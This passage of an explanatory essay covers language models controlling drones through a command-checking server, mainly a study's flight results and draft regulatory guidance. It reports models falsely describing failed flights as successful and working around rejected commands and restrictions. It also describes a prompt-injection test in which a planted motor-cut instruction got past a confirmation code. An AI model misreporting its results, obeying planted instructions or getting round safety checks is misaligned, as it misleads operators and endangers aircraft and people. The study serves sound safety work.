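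Changing an altitude without replanning can also be dangerous. Suppose the model commands an altitude of 200 metres to clear a ridge, but the layer lowers it to its 120-metre ceiling. The drone would then fly towards the ridge at a legal height, but too low to clear it. Rejecting the command would be safer, because the model could then plan a route around the ridge.

### Tests on simulated and real drones

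Ramos Silva and Burke tested a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Their server offers a language model 98 functions for flying a drone and checks each command before passing it on. Earlier tests of drone agents had mostly scored answers or written plans, whereas this one scored what the aircraft did, in simulation and then on small quadcopters in netted cages. Eleven models flew most of the simulated missions:

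| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six routine missions on one autopilot | 8 of 11 models passed at least 90% of their flights |
| The same, with a ten-second hold counted | 1 of 11 models passed at least 90% |
| Find the nearest hospital, fly there and return | 37 of 51 flights passed |
| Supervise a long survey | 3 of 9 flights passed |
| Obey an order to fly far outside the boundary | None of 110 aircraft left; models declined 48 times and the server blocked 62 |
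| Real quadcopters | 25 of 27 flights passed |

The strongest result is for the boundary check. With another server that had no such check, the drone left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 flights. This is good evidence that a simple check can keep a drone inside the permitted zone even when the model accepts a bad order, at least for a flat boundary in a simulator.

The models were poor at timing. When asked to hold for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 flights, because a model has no clock and can let time pass only by calling another function. Ordinary software, rather than a model, should therefore count down the ten minutes a drone may circle, because it can do this reliably.

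The models' reports to the operator were also unreliable, describing 62 of 124 failed flights as successful. In one case, the drone should have been back at its launch point, but the message reporting the mission complete gave a position more than a kilometre away. In 28 of the 62 cases, a false or misleading message from the server contributed to the error, often the word "success" when the server had only accepted a command. A supervisor with thirty drones should therefore read the outcome from flight data and ignore the model's summary.

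One safeguard, a confirmation code, failed completely with some models. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server required the model to return a one-time code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction to cut the motors in the text the model was reading. One model returned the code and cut them in all ten of its trials, though the simulated aircraft was on the ground each time. The code stopped accidental and forged commands, but it did not stop a model that kept following the planted instruction. The researchers recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor send, such as a button for the operator to press.

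When the server rejects a command, the model can also look for another way to complete the mission. It still completed the mission in 22 of 27 routine flights with a rejected command. This is useful if the model finds a legal detour, but dangerous if it finds a gap in the checks. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

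Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves and changed some of the scoring afterwards. They replaced some failed flights with repeats but never replaced a successful one, so some of the pass rates are probably too high. A script without any model passed the routine missions and flew them faster, which suggests that a model is worth its extra risk only for tasks that nobody can script beforehand. They did not test ambiguous instructions or a change of plan in flight, so the results give little evidence of whether a language model would choose well between waiting at the motorway and diverting to C.

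European regulators seem to be moving towards relying on the checks rather than the model. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, draft guidance from EASA treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component and would not let it contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. An operator could use the model to propose a diversion, but the safety case would have to rest on other software that engineers had verified.

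### Wishes that nobody wrote down

A monitor can keep the drone out of closed airspace, but it can't enforce a preference that the customer never stated. If a language model diverts the drone to C when the clinic would have preferred its medicines returned to A, the flight still passes every altitude and boundary check. If nobody entered a temperature limit for the medicines, the drone could also circle legally in the sun until they spoil.

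At the end of one demonstration flight in the helicopter tests, senior Marine officers were waiting to see the aircraft. The software chose a landing spot that met all its requirements, but the safety pilot took over and landed where the officers could see the helicopter better. The software's choice was harmless, but no proof or run-time check would have caught it, because it broke no rule.

Showing people the plan before take-off can reveal some of these wishes. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a pilot asked for a patrol of nearby forests without saying how many drones to use. The model's plan used one by default, and the pilot changed the number to five after seeing it. A language model could also generate questions for the clinic, such as "If the drone can't reach B, should it bring the medicines back to A?" The operator could then add the answer to the mission as an ordinary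 requirement and check the drone's decisions against it.
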